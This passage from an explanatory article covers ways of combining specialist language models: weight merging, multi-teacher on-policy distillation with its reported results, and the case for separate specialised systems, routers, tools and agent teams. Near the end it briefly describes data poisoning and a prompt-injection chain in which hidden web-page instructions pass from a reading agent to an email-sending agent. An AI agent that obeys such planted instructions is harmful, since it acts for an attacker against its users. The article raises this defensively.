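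$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\phi_k - \theta_0)$$

The table uses λ = 1, which keeps the whole change to the first weight. On the second weight, the changes of −0.6 and +1.0 partly cancel. Setting λ = 1/K gives the plain average. A larger λ preserves more of each specialist but also adds more of their conflicting changes.

TIES is meant to avoid such cancellation. It discards the smallest changes, which in this example removes both changes to the third weight. For each remaining weight, it finds the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. It therefore keeps the conversation specialist's change to the second weight and discards the mathematics specialist's.

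None of these methods involves checking what the merged model does, so the result can depend heavily on which method is used. When Ma and colleagues merged three specialists, averaging kept 33% of the specialists' gains and task arithmetic kept 86%.

### Having the specialists grade the student

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, or MOPD, combines the specialists' behaviour instead of their weights. It has five steps:

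1. The developer fine-tunes a model on examples from every domain and saves the result as the shared checkpoint.
2. Copies of the checkpoint train separately by RL, each on one domain, and become the specialists. Their weights then stay fixed.
3. Another copy becomes the student. It receives a prompt, say a mathematics problem, and writes its own answer.
4. The mathematics specialist reads that answer and computes, at every position, how probable it finds each possible next token.
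5. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's, and training continues with prompts from all the domains.

The quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{d(x)}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the student's answer, and |y| is the answer's length in tokens. The two distributions are those of the student and of the specialist for the prompt's domain. D is the reverse KL divergence, which uses the student's probabilities as the weights.

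A simple implementation grades only the token the student wrote. The grade is the logarithm of the specialist's probability for that token divided by the student's. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the specialist gives it 0.8, the grade is +0.47 and the token becomes more likely. If the student gave it 0.4 and the specialist gives it 0.1, the grade is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely.

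The specialist's feedback on each token is much more informative than a verifiable reward. Under ordinary RL, a 2,000-token solution with one wrong step gets a single low score that counts against every token. A good specialist gives the wrong step a low probability, so most of the correction applies to that step.

### Why this isn't imitation

The developer could instead train the student to imitate the specialists' best answers. The student would then practise only on text that a specialist had written, but in use it has to continue its own text, including mistakes that the specialists' answers may never contain. In MOPD the student practises on text it has written itself.

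The direction of the KL divergence also differs. Imitation weights each possibility by the specialist's probability, so the student must learn everything the specialist might write. The reverse KL divergence weights them by the student's probability, so the student mainly has to stop writing things the specialist wouldn't.

Suppose a specialist divides its probability almost equally between two good methods, A and B, and gives a hopeless method, C, a probability of 0.001. One student uses A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each. Another uses A and B 40% each and C 20%. Weighted by the specialist's probabilities, the divergence is 1.61 for the first student and 0.22 for the second, so imitation favours the second, even though it fails a fifth of the time. Weighted by each student's own probabilities, the divergence is 0.64 for the first and 0.88 for the second, so imitation favours the first,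 which is more reliable. A small student that can't learn both methods well is better off learning one.

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with the alternatives on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software repair. MOPD kept 94% of the specialists' gains on average across the three domains. Joint RL kept 88%, task arithmetic 86%, imitation of the specialists' answers 82%, and RL on one domain after another 78%.

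MOPD's lead over joint RL is less certain than it looks. More than half of it comes from software repair, where MOPD solved 50.4% of the problems and joint RL solved 48.8%, a difference of eight problems on a benchmark of 500, each attempted once. Ma and colleagues also report that MOPD needed far fewer training samples than joint RL. In instruction following, for example, it needed about 25,000 to reach the specialist's level. That comparison leaves out the roughly 150,000 to 175,000 answers each specialist had trained on.

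### From MiMo-V2-Flash to DeepSeek-V4

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (January 2026) introduced the method in a model with 309 billion weights. It gives the "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse, as a reason for not simply adding more training. Most of Xiaomi's teachers were RL specialists, but the web-search teacher came from SFT, and an earlier version of the student was the teacher for general knowledge and writing. By default, Xiaomi also added an ordinary reward for the outcome to the specialists' grades.

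| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
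| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

In mathematics, programming and tool use, the student matched or slightly beat its teachers, perhaps because of the added outcome reward or because training in one domain helped another. In web search, the student kept only 32% of the teacher's gain, which contradicts the report's claim that it can "perfectly master teacher expertise". Creative writing fell by four points even though the student's earlier version was there to protect it, a worrying result for a method meant to stop the see-saw.

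Other developers adopted the method within months. According to *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers, and Kimi K3 learned from nine that differed in domain and in how long they reasoned. NVIDIA's later Nemotron models also use the method. The Beam report describes combining an agentic expert, trained for tasks that take many actions, with an alignment expert.

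A developer can also repeat the cycle. Ma and colleagues used their combined model as the checkpoint for new specialists in mathematics and instruction following, then distilled those into a single model again. The share of the original specialists' gains that the combined model kept rose from 94% to 99%.

### What plain MOPD leaves behind

Reports on large models rarely explain which parts of the method matter, because nobody repeats the training enough times to find out. Gao and colleagues tested the method on a model small enough for repeated experiments. They fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B-Base, which has three billion weights, on a mixture of mathematics, programming and instruction following, then trained an RL specialist in each area from that checkpoint. Every training prompt carried a label that matched it with the right specialist as its teacher, so poor results couldn't come from choosing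 the wrong one.

They measured success by the recovery rate, the share of the specialists' gain that one combined model retains:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{combined}} - S_{\text{checkpoint}}}{S_{\text{specialists}} - S_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

Each S is the average of the three domain scores. The checkpoint scored 25.67. Answering each domain's questions with its own specialist gave 32.35, and the model from plain MOPD scored 28.05. Its recovery rate was therefore

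$$\frac{28.05 - 25.67}{32.35 - 25.67} = \frac{2.38}{6.68} = 35.6\%$$

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Instructions | Average | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 | 0 |
| Weight averaging | 19.95 | 19.79 | 43.86 | 27.87 | 32.9 |
| Plain MOPD | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 | 35.6 |
| Joint RL | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 28.96 | 49.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 22.34 | 22.44 | 46.60 | 30.46 | 71.7 |
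| Open-MOPD (corrected method) | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 | 83.4 |
| Three separate specialists | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 | 100 |

Plain MOPD did only slightly better than averaging the weights and clearly worse than task arithmetic, which needs no further training. Most of the loss came from putting three domains into one student, not from the grading. When Gao and colleagues trained three separate students, each with one specialist, the students together recovered 88%.

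Contradictions between the specialists are unlikely to be the main cause. The researchers compared the probabilities that all three specialists gave the same tokens. On average, the highest probability was only about 1.13 times the lowest, and it was more than 2.7 times the lowest for just 0.62% of tokens. Leaving out the tokens the specialists disagreed on most made the student slightly worse. The updates could still conflict inside the network even though the specialists mostly agree about tokens.

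The main cause was answer length. Plain MOPD averaged the loss over all the tokens in a batch, which gives more weight to domains with long answers, as it does in joint RL. Instruction-following made up 20.3% of the prompts but 0.99% of the tokens, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 in the other two domains.

### Three corrections and one change of settings

Open-MOPD first gives each domain a third of the total weight, so each instruction-following token counts about 33 times as much as before, and tokens from the other domains count about two-thirds as much. This raised the average score from 28.05 to 29.22. Nearly all of the improvement was in instruction following, while the mathematics score fell by 0.7 points.

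Giving each domain an equal share of tokens balances training only at first. As the student approaches a specialist, the grades shrink towards zero, and this happens sooner for instruction following than for programming. Open-MOPD therefore moves weight towards the domains with the largest remaining gaps between student and specialist, which added another 0.72 points. The opposite rule, which boosts domains with small grades, gives ever more weight to skills the student has already learned, and training with it collapsed at step 74.

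The remaining correction deals with outdated grades. To save computation, developers often make several updates from one batch of answers. But each grade compares the specialist's probability with the student's, which changes after every update. Open-MOPD recalculates the student's probability each time, which added 0.81 points with no measurable overhead.

Only about 29 percentage points of the rise in recovery from 35.6% to 83.4% came from these corrections. The other 18 came from new settings, as Gao and colleagues also switched to four updates per batch of answers and a batch four times as large for the final result. Plain MOPD scored 29.28 with those settings, a recovery rate of 54.0%. With one update per batch, the first two corrections brought recovery to 64%, still below task arithmetic.

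Ma and colleagues had found the opposite order, with MOPD ahead of task arithmetic. This may be because their formula averages within each answer first, so short replies keep their full weight, and 35% of their prompts were for instruction following. The version that Gao and colleagues call plain did not preserve the weight of short replies. The models also differed tenfold in size, which may have contributed to the different results.

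### Specialists that have drifted further

RL tends to keep a specialist close to the checkpoint it started from, as the experiments on forgetting showed. Many commercial specialists also go through extensive SFT, which can move them much further away. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied six such specialists at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. All six came from one model with 35 billion weights that can also process images.

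They measured closeness by overlap, the share of the student's 32 most probable next tokens that are also in the specialist's top 32. At the start, overlap ranged from 69% for general reasoning to 86% for perception. The table compares recovery rates in the two studies.

| Method | Gao and colleagues, three RL specialists | Liang and colleagues, six drifted specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 32.9 | 24.1 |
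| Plain MOPD | 35.6 | 30.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 71.7 | 37.1 |
| TIES | not tested | 42.3 |
| Open-MOPD | 83.4 | 69.2 |
| Full Branch and Consolidate recipe | not tested | 97.0 |

The four methods tested in both studies rank in the same order, but merging alone fell further behind when the specialists had drifted. Task arithmetic was 12 points behind Open-MOPD with the closer specialists and 32 points behind with the drifted ones. The size of this change is uncertain because Liang and colleagues reproduced only the central idea of Open-MOPD, and the studies used different models and tasks. There are still good reasons to expect a wider gap with drifted specialists.

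Merging relies on the specialists' changes adding up. For small changes δ₁ and δ₂, the merged model's gain in total score is roughly

$$G_1 + G_2 + \delta_1^{\top} H\, \delta_2$$

where the two Gs are the gains from each change alone, H describes how the score curves as the weights move, and the last term is the interaction between the changes. Doubling both changes roughly doubles the gains but quadruples the interaction. If two specialists gain 10 points each and the interaction costs 2, the merged model loses 10% of the total gain. With changes twice as large, the gains are about 20 each, the interaction costs 8, and the loss is 20%.

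Some skills also appear only when a model's weights are close to the specialist's, and a merged model's weights are much further away. Liang and colleagues moved the student's weights gradually from the checkpoint towards each specialist's. Business understanding improved almost at once, but general reasoning and multi-step business tasks improved little, or got worse, until the weights were close to the specialist's.

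A large distance between specialist and student hurts distillation for a different reason. The specialist scores only the tokens the student generates, and a very different student seldom generates tokens to which the specialist assigns high probability, so it gets many low scores and few examples of anything better. Ma and colleagues showed this by replacing their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much stronger model that hadn't come from the student's checkpoint. The starting KL divergence was about 0.19 instead of 0.04, and the student's average on two mathematics contests fell from 50.0% before distillation to 48.6%. With a version of the loss that compares the specialist's 64 most probable tokens, training broke down and the student solved fewer than 1% of the problems.

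### How the full recipe reaches 97%

Liang and colleagues use merging to bring the student closer to the specialists before distillation. They average the weights of the checkpoint and all six specialists, which raises the overlap by 2.5 to 6.5 points. They then train mainly on prompts that a specialist answers correctly and the original student doesn't, and repeat the ones the student keeps getting wrong. Each specialist has equal weight in the loss, however long its answers are. To keep the new student from drifting too far, they also use a frozen copy of the merged model as a teacher on prompts the original student could already handle.

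The table shows the recovery rate after this stage, and after the same stage with one element changed.

| Version | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete stage | 91.3 |
| Random prompts | 77.4 |
| Grades only the token the student wrote | 72.6 |
| Starts from the checkpoint instead of the merged model | 71.4 |
| No frozen copy as a teacher | 60.8 |
| Averages the loss over all tokens | 60.7 |
| Weights the KL divergence by the specialist's probabilities | 44.6 |

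Averaging over all tokens did serious damage here too, even to multi-step business tasks, which had the largest share of the tokens but still ended below the original student. Grading only the written token lowered the score by 19 points, whereas Ma and colleagues found it slightly better than comparing 64 tokens. Grading one token may be enough when the specialist is similar to the student, but when they differ more, the student also needs to see what the specialist would have written instead.

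After this stage, the student still lagged far behind its specialist only in general reasoning. The researchers merged that specialist into the student again and ran ten more updates. The merge had pushed the student away from the domain-reasoning specialist, so they brought it back as a teacher too. Recovery rose to 97.0%. This extra work took 35 hours of GPU time, compared with 550 for the main stage.

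The percentage makes small differences look large. The specialists' average gain over the checkpoint was only 3.57 points, so the rise from 91.3% to 97.0% is about 0.2 points on the benchmarks, most of which are internal to the company. In the average, a large gain in one skill can also offset a shortfall in another. The final model recovered 155% of the gain in perception but between 84% and 97% in each of the other five skills. Business understanding and domain reasoning both lost almost a point during the last ten updates. For a developer who wants balanced capability, the lowest of the six figures is more useful than the average.

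A second experiment used public models and data, with five specialists in medicine, law, finance, instruction following and tool use. The recipe recovered 97.5%, but IM-MOPD, an earlier method that also starts from a merged model, recovered 94.1%. Plain MOPD recovered 71.0%, far more than the 30.0% in the company's setting, even though three of the five specialists started with an overlap below 70%. Overlap alone evidently doesn't predict how well distillation will work. It may matter for individual skills, though, since medicine had the lowest overlap and plain MOPD made the student worse at it.

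### Tasks the specialists never graded

All these recovery rates measure skills for which there was a specialist and suitable training prompts. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how well students perform beyond those skills. Their clearest test used a tiny model trained from scratch on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. A specialist then learned problems with 11 to 14 operations by RL, and a student learned from the specialist on the same problems. The student gained 93% to 96% as much as the specialist on that range, but only 76% to 86% as much on problems with 15 to 17 operations, which neither had trained on.

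With Qwen3-8B, the researchers trained specialists on three sets of mathematics problems and tested their students on both easier and harder benchmarks. Students of a single specialist reached 97% of their teachers' scores on the easier benchmarks. On the harder ones, they scored 8.6 points below the model they had started from, a smaller loss than the specialists' 11.4 points. Students of several specialists lost 11.2 points on average, compared with 15.7 after joint RL.

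The way Wang and colleagues sorted the benchmarks exaggerates this contrast. They counted a benchmark as close to the training data only if all three specialists had kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it. The other group therefore included every benchmark on which a specialist had fallen to 97% or less, and a student that copies its teacher will tend to lose ground there as well. A test with Qwen3-32B as the teacher is less open to this objection, because that model generally did better than the student's starting model on the harder problems too. The student still ended 3.0 points below its starting score on those problems, so even a strong teacher did not protect skills that the prompts didn't exercise.

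That experiment also shows that a teacher from outside the student's own training isn't always harmful, even though Ma and colleagues' substitution failed. Qwen3-8B had learned from larger models in its family, so it may already have behaved much like Qwen3-32B.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether separately taught skills work together. One student learned programming from one teacher and the use of long documents from another, and improved on all three tests of the separate skills. On questions about code in long documents, it scored 44%, the same as before, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%. These scores are all even numbers, which suggests the test had only about 50 questions, but other combinations also fell short. A student taught programming and tool use repaired 8.1% of real software faults, up from 6.6%, while its teacher repaired 9.8%. A student taught mathematics and the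 use of long documents gained five points on one test of the combined skills and lost one point on another.

A model can match every specialist in that specialist's domain and still handle tasks that mix skills no better than before. This matters for balanced capability because real work constantly mixes skills.

Broader prompts reduced the forgetting. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the school mathematics problems with more varied ones and kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student beat its starting model on all five mathematics benchmarks. But for the two hardest, they counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. In another experiment, they added programming prompts graded by the original model, which played much the same role as the frozen copy in Liang and colleagues' recipe. Five of eight scores outside the training domain improved, and the score on AIME 2025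 rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, slightly above the original model's. The school mathematics score fell by only 0.2 points.

### Restoring general skills after domain training

The same idea can repair a model that has become too specialised. A company that lacks the old examples needed for replay usually still has the original model. The original can serve as the teacher for general prompts, while a frozen copy of the specialised model serves as the teacher for prompts in its domain. Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested this on models tuned for role-playing and for medicine in *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*. The general score is an average over 13 benchmarks.

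| Model | Role-playing: general | Role-playing: domain | Medicine: general | Medicine: domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.9 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 56.5 |
| After SFT on the domain | 41.1 | 41.1 | 50.0 | 61.0 |
| After plain MOPD | 52.1 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 60.8 |
| After the improved method | 54.4 | 45.0 | 55.9 | 61.0 |

Plain MOPD restored 69% of the general ability lost in role-playing training but only 19% of that lost in medical training. The improved method restored 84% and 62% respectively, without reducing domain performance.

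A student model mostly writes tokens to which it already gives a high probability, so it seldom writes one to which the teacher model gives a much higher probability. Liu and colleagues therefore have the student write several extra answers with more randomness. They keep the answers in which the tokens that the teacher prefers get higher grades, on average, than in the student's ordinary answer.

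They also filter the grades. Suppose four possible next tokens are equally good, and the teacher gives each a probability of 0.25 while the student gives one of them 0.4. The grade for that token is negative, so the update makes a good token less likely. This brings the student closer to the teacher's distribution but doesn't improve its answers. The filter drops such updates by checking whether the token is typical under the teacher's distribution. In the role-playing experiment, this filter alone barely changed the general score, and nearly all of the improvement in that score came from the extra answers.

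The medical result also depends heavily on two of the 13 benchmarks, which account for about three-quarters of the improved method's advantage over plain MOPD. One is IFEval, the test of simple instructions, on which the original model scored 84.7%. Medical training reduced that to 49.0%, plain MOPD left it at 48.1%, and the improved method raised it to 71.5%.

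## When separate specialised systems are the better design

A developer who has trained good specialists can also leave them separate and send each task to the right one. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should generally aim for specialists. The team, which includes the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, points out that people aren't all-round thinkers either. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is weak compared with a good chess program. They think different AIs should fold proteins and laundry, and that developers should judge a system by how fast it learns useful new tasks.

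Much of the case for separate specialised systems is that a fixed amount of computing power, spread over more tasks, leaves less for each. Training one model on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them, a problem researchers call negative transfer. Conflicting gradients are one cause. Advocates' main example of success is AlphaFold, which greatly improved the prediction of protein structures with a design and training specific to that problem.

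The resource argument is weaker if the tasks have something in common. Suppose each of ten skills takes 10 units of computing to learn shared background, such as grammar, and 4 to learn the skill itself. Ten specialists trained from scratch need 140 units, while one model that learns the background once needs 50. AlphaFold isn't conclusive evidence for specialisation, because Goldfeder and colleagues cite no experiment in which adding other tasks made it worse. Negative transfer does occur, but NVIDIA found in the joint training of Nemotron 3 Nano that it isn't inevitable.

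### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result from the 1990s. In a simple example, three objects are each labelled "yes" or "no", so there are eight possible labellings. A learner sees that the first two are "yes" and has to predict the third. Two of the eight labellings fit these labels, one with "yes" for the third object and one with "no". If all eight are equally likely, either prediction is right half the time.

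The same holds for any number of objects. If F is the set of all possible labellings, every learner L has the same average accuracy on the examples it hasn't seen:

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \text{accuracy}_{\text{unseen}}(L, f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

A specialised learner also scores 50% when averaged over all possible labellings, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to a general one. The theorem does prove that a learner must make assumptions about its problems to do better than chance, but those assumptions don't have to be specific to one field.

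Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems share much structure. They measure structure by the length of the shortest computer program that can reproduce the data. The theorem averages over all possible labellings of the data, nearly all of which are random noise that no short program can reproduce. For 1,000 random yes-or-no labels, the chance that some program at least 100 bits shorter than the list can reproduce them is at most about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. But the researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tested to well below their original size. They also rearranged tables about subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for pictures. The networks still learned to predict the labels, although the tables had no spatial structure.

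One general system can also try several methods and keep the best, at little cost in reliability. If it picks one of N trained models using n fresh examples, a standard bound limits how far the chosen model's true error can exceed its measured error, with probability 1 − δ:

$$\text{true error} \le \text{measured error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points for a single model and 2.2 points for the best of 1,000.

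The theorem counts against a system that excels at every computable task, which was one of Goldfeder and colleagues' targets. It doesn't show that mathematics, programming and conversation need separate models, and it doesn't explain brittleness. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish a problem that a learner can't learn from a model that fails on altered examples of a problem it has learned.

### Systems that people can specify and check

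A more practical argument comes from engineering. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) defines a specialised system as one that offers few services to outside users, however complicated it is inside. Engineers can write down what such a system should do, test it separately and replace it if it fails. The paper's example is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does only this, experts have been able to study it thoroughly for years, and other software relies on it widely.

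A specialised part also needs few permissions. A program that translates messages doesn't need access to the camera or the file system, so an attacker who takes it over can do less damage. Large general models, by contrast, train on data from so many sources that a malicious example doesn't stand out among the harmless ones. They also accept long prompts, which give an attacker more room for instructions that bypass their rules.

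These security arguments concern size and data as much as specialisation. A recommendation system with trillions of weights can count as specialised under El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition, and its size would still make it vulnerable. They also concede that learned systems are hard to specify. A programmer can prove that a sorting program always sorts, but nobody can write down exactly what makes a translation good. They suggest specifying who makes the decisions for such tasks and how, much as a constitution sets out how to make laws without listing the right sentence for every crime.

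A precise specification doesn't guarantee a robust specialised system either. KataGo plays one game with exact rules, and a much weaker program has still beaten it.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss a statistical argument against their own position, known as Stein's paradox. Suppose a statistician estimates ten unrelated quantities, each from one measurement with an error variance of 1. Estimating each separately gives a total expected squared error of 10. Pooling them, by pulling all ten estimates towards a common point, gives a total between 2 and 10, depending on the true values. They reply that pooling may take more computation and lets bad data in one group affect the others. The paradox also concerns only the total error, so pooling can make the estimate of an unusual quantity worse.

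### Small models in biology

In biology, some small specialised models outperform much larger ones. *Scaling down protein language modeling with MSA Pairformer* describes a model with 111 million weights that predicts which parts of a folded protein touch. It scored 6 percentage points higher than ESM2-15B, a protein model about 135 times larger. Ye, Benegas and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for DNA in *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star*. GPN-Star has 200 million weights and took several days to train on eight graphics processors. It identified harmful mutations better than Evo 2, which has 40 billion weights and took several months to train on more than 2,000 newer processors.

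Both small models receive matching sequences from related proteins or species as input, which gives them information that the larger models have to store in their weights. If a position in the genome has stayed the same across many mammals, a mutation there is probably harmful, because natural selection has removed such mutations. GPN-Star's input directly shows which positions have stayed the same.

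The larger rivals were also biology models, so these results are weak evidence of how a specialist compares with a general assistant. Narrower models also didn't always do better. GPN-Star, which covers the whole genome, clearly beat three models built only for promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, but it fell slightly behind protein-specific models in predicting the results of laboratory tests on proteins. *A foundational model for joint sequence-function multi-species modeling at scale* presents a broader model, trained on about 16,000 kinds of measurement and annotation from 24 animal and plant species. Its developers say it outperforms the leading alternatives at predicting those measurements.

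It's also unclear which design choices matter. MSA Pairformer learns to weight some related sequences more than others, but an outside analysis, *MSA-based pLMs encode evolutionary distance but don’t reliably exploit it*, found that the model's use of evolutionary distance contributed little to the accuracy of contact prediction.

### Medicine and finance

In fields that depend on language, general models have often caught up with specialists. Bloomberg trained an early specialist model, BloombergGPT, in 2023, partly on 363 billion tokens of financial text. According to *InvestPhilBench* (2026), later research in finance shows that specialised training helps with simple tasks, such as judging whether a news item is positive, but doesn't close the gap with leading general models in complex reasoning.

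Newer comparisons also found general models that outscored specialised ones. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents, using F1, a score that falls both when a model misses errors and when it reports false ones. The finance model DianJin-R1-7B scored 15.8%, better than the general model it came from, but Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored 40.0%. In medicine, GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% on *LiveMedBench* (2026), well above the best medical model.

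Comparisons between specialised and general models mix the effect of specialised training with the effect of the base model, because a specialised model is usually built on an older or smaller base. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two effects. Medical training improved two small models by about 17% and 20% relative to their own base models, but the untuned Qwen3-8B still had the highest average of the models tested. *Medmarks* (2026) also found that medical versions beat their base models on most datasets. Specialised training therefore often improves a model, but a newer general model can soon overtake it.

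Some tests show no benefit from specialised training, even when a model is compared with the general model it was built from. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested how well models critically assess biomedical articles, and the general versions sometimes did better than the medical ones. *MedMeta* (2026) tested how well models write the conclusions of reviews that combine several medical studies. Google's medical model MedGemma wrote better conclusions than the general Gemma when both relied on memory, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers supplied relevant documents. If specialised training mainly adds facts, a good search system can replace much of it.

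Specialised training is more useful when a developer needs a small model. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that MedGemma, with 27 billion weights, beat the larger general models Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 on medical questions. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight model on German medical text in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026). After this training, the model won about 3.5 times as many comparisons with a 24-billion-weight general model as it had before, but it also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

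Finance has contrary results too, though they come from developers reporting on their own models. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) reports that a finance model with 32 billion weights beat general models such as Qwen3 on financial tasks and kept its general skills. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) makes a similar claim for models with 8 to 70 billion weights.

### Two opposite results for doctors' tools

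Tests of complete medical products conflict even more. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two tools made for doctors. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini answered 97.4% of medical licensing questions correctly and OpenEvidence 89.6%. On realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer thought the general models' high scores might well be right but objected to fundamental flaws in the study's design.

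*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In the study, 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to 620 real questions from doctors, without knowing which system had written which answer. The table shows each system's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
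|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company sent out the surveys, so the test probably suited its product. Its lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1 points on questions from an independent benchmark. GPT-5.5 may have lost partly because it wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long.

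Passing an examination and giving a doctor a well-sourced answer are different tasks, so both results could be right. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was in the quality of its sources. A specialised product may therefore do better because of the documents it can find, whatever model it uses. Neither study measured whether patients did better, and the journalist Simon Spichak notes a general lack of independent evidence on that question.

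### Routers

A developer who keeps several models needs a way to combine them. One way is to use a router, which reads each request and selects a model to answer it. That model receives the request, usually with the conversation so far, and its answer goes straight to the user.

Suppose two specialists each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 60% in the other's, while a general model answers 82% correctly in both. If a router sends each question to the right specialist with probability r, the specialists together score 0.9r + 0.6(1 − r), which beats the general model only if r is above about 0.73. A router can easily achieve this when each question falls clearly into one field. But when a question needs both skills, the router has no correct choice, because either specialist will be weak at part of it.

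OpenAI's GPT-5 brought routing to a mass audience in August 2025. Its router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which differed in effort rather than subject. The choice depended on how difficult the request seemed, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked the model to think hard. The router failed for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Within days, OpenAI let paying users choose the mode themselves again. In December 2025, it stopped routing automatically for users on its free and cheapest paid plans, who then got the fast model unless they asked for reasoning.

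A router of this kind has to estimate how hard a problem is before any model has tried it. The car-wash question is short and looks trivial, so a router could easily send it to the model least likely to account for the need to bring the car.

### A general model with narrow tools

Developers can also let a general model call specialised programs, or tools. The developer describes each tool and the inputs it accepts. To use one, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software then runs the tool and inserts the result into the model's text, and the model continues its answer.

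The tool receives only what the model sends. Suppose a dose calculator multiplies a patient's weight in kilograms by 2 milligrams. If the patient weighs 70 kilograms but the model enters the weight in pounds, 154, the calculator returns 308 milligrams instead of 140. Testing the calculator separately would not reveal this problem, because the calculator worked correctly. An input check can reject a missing unit or an impossible weight, but it would miss this error because a patient can weigh 154 kilograms.

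The model may also lack a tool it needs. R&D World describes a user who asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it seconds later and was told the run had taken 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Altman explained that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. Adding one would be far easier than training a language model to measure time, though the model would still have to use it. Even a correct call isn't enough if the model then makes a mistake, as in the axolotl example.

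Narrow models can also serve as tools for other specialised systems. Ye and colleagues added GPN-Star's predictions to a program that searches for links between rare mutations and human traits. The program then found 402 genes on average, up from 383, and more of its findings matched those of larger studies.

### Several agents with set roles

A developer can also divide a job among agents, which are models that act over many steps. One might plan a program, another write it and a third test it, exchanging messages, plans and files as they work. The agents are often the same model with different instructions. Dividing the job then gives each agent less text to keep track of and lets one check another's work, but it adds no specialist knowledge.

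Information can get lost when separate systems hand work to one another. If a requirement has a 95% chance of surviving each handover, it has only a 77% chance of surviving five. A system that receives a summary can't tell what the summary left out. Passing on the whole history avoids this, but then every system has to read everything, which removes much of the benefit of dividing the work.

A testing agent is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the coding agent. Suppose the coding agent makes a serious error in 10% of programs. If the testing agent misses a fifth of these errors, 2% of programs ship with a serious error. If both agents are copies of one model and misread the request in the same way, the testing agent might miss four-fifths of the errors, and 8% of programs would ship with one.

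Developers can give agents with separate roles separate permissions, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend. For example, an agent that reads unfamiliar web pages doesn't need permission to send email. But if a page contains hidden instructions and the reading agent copies them into its summary, the agent that sends email may follow them. Limited permissions therefore help only if something also checks what passes between the agents.

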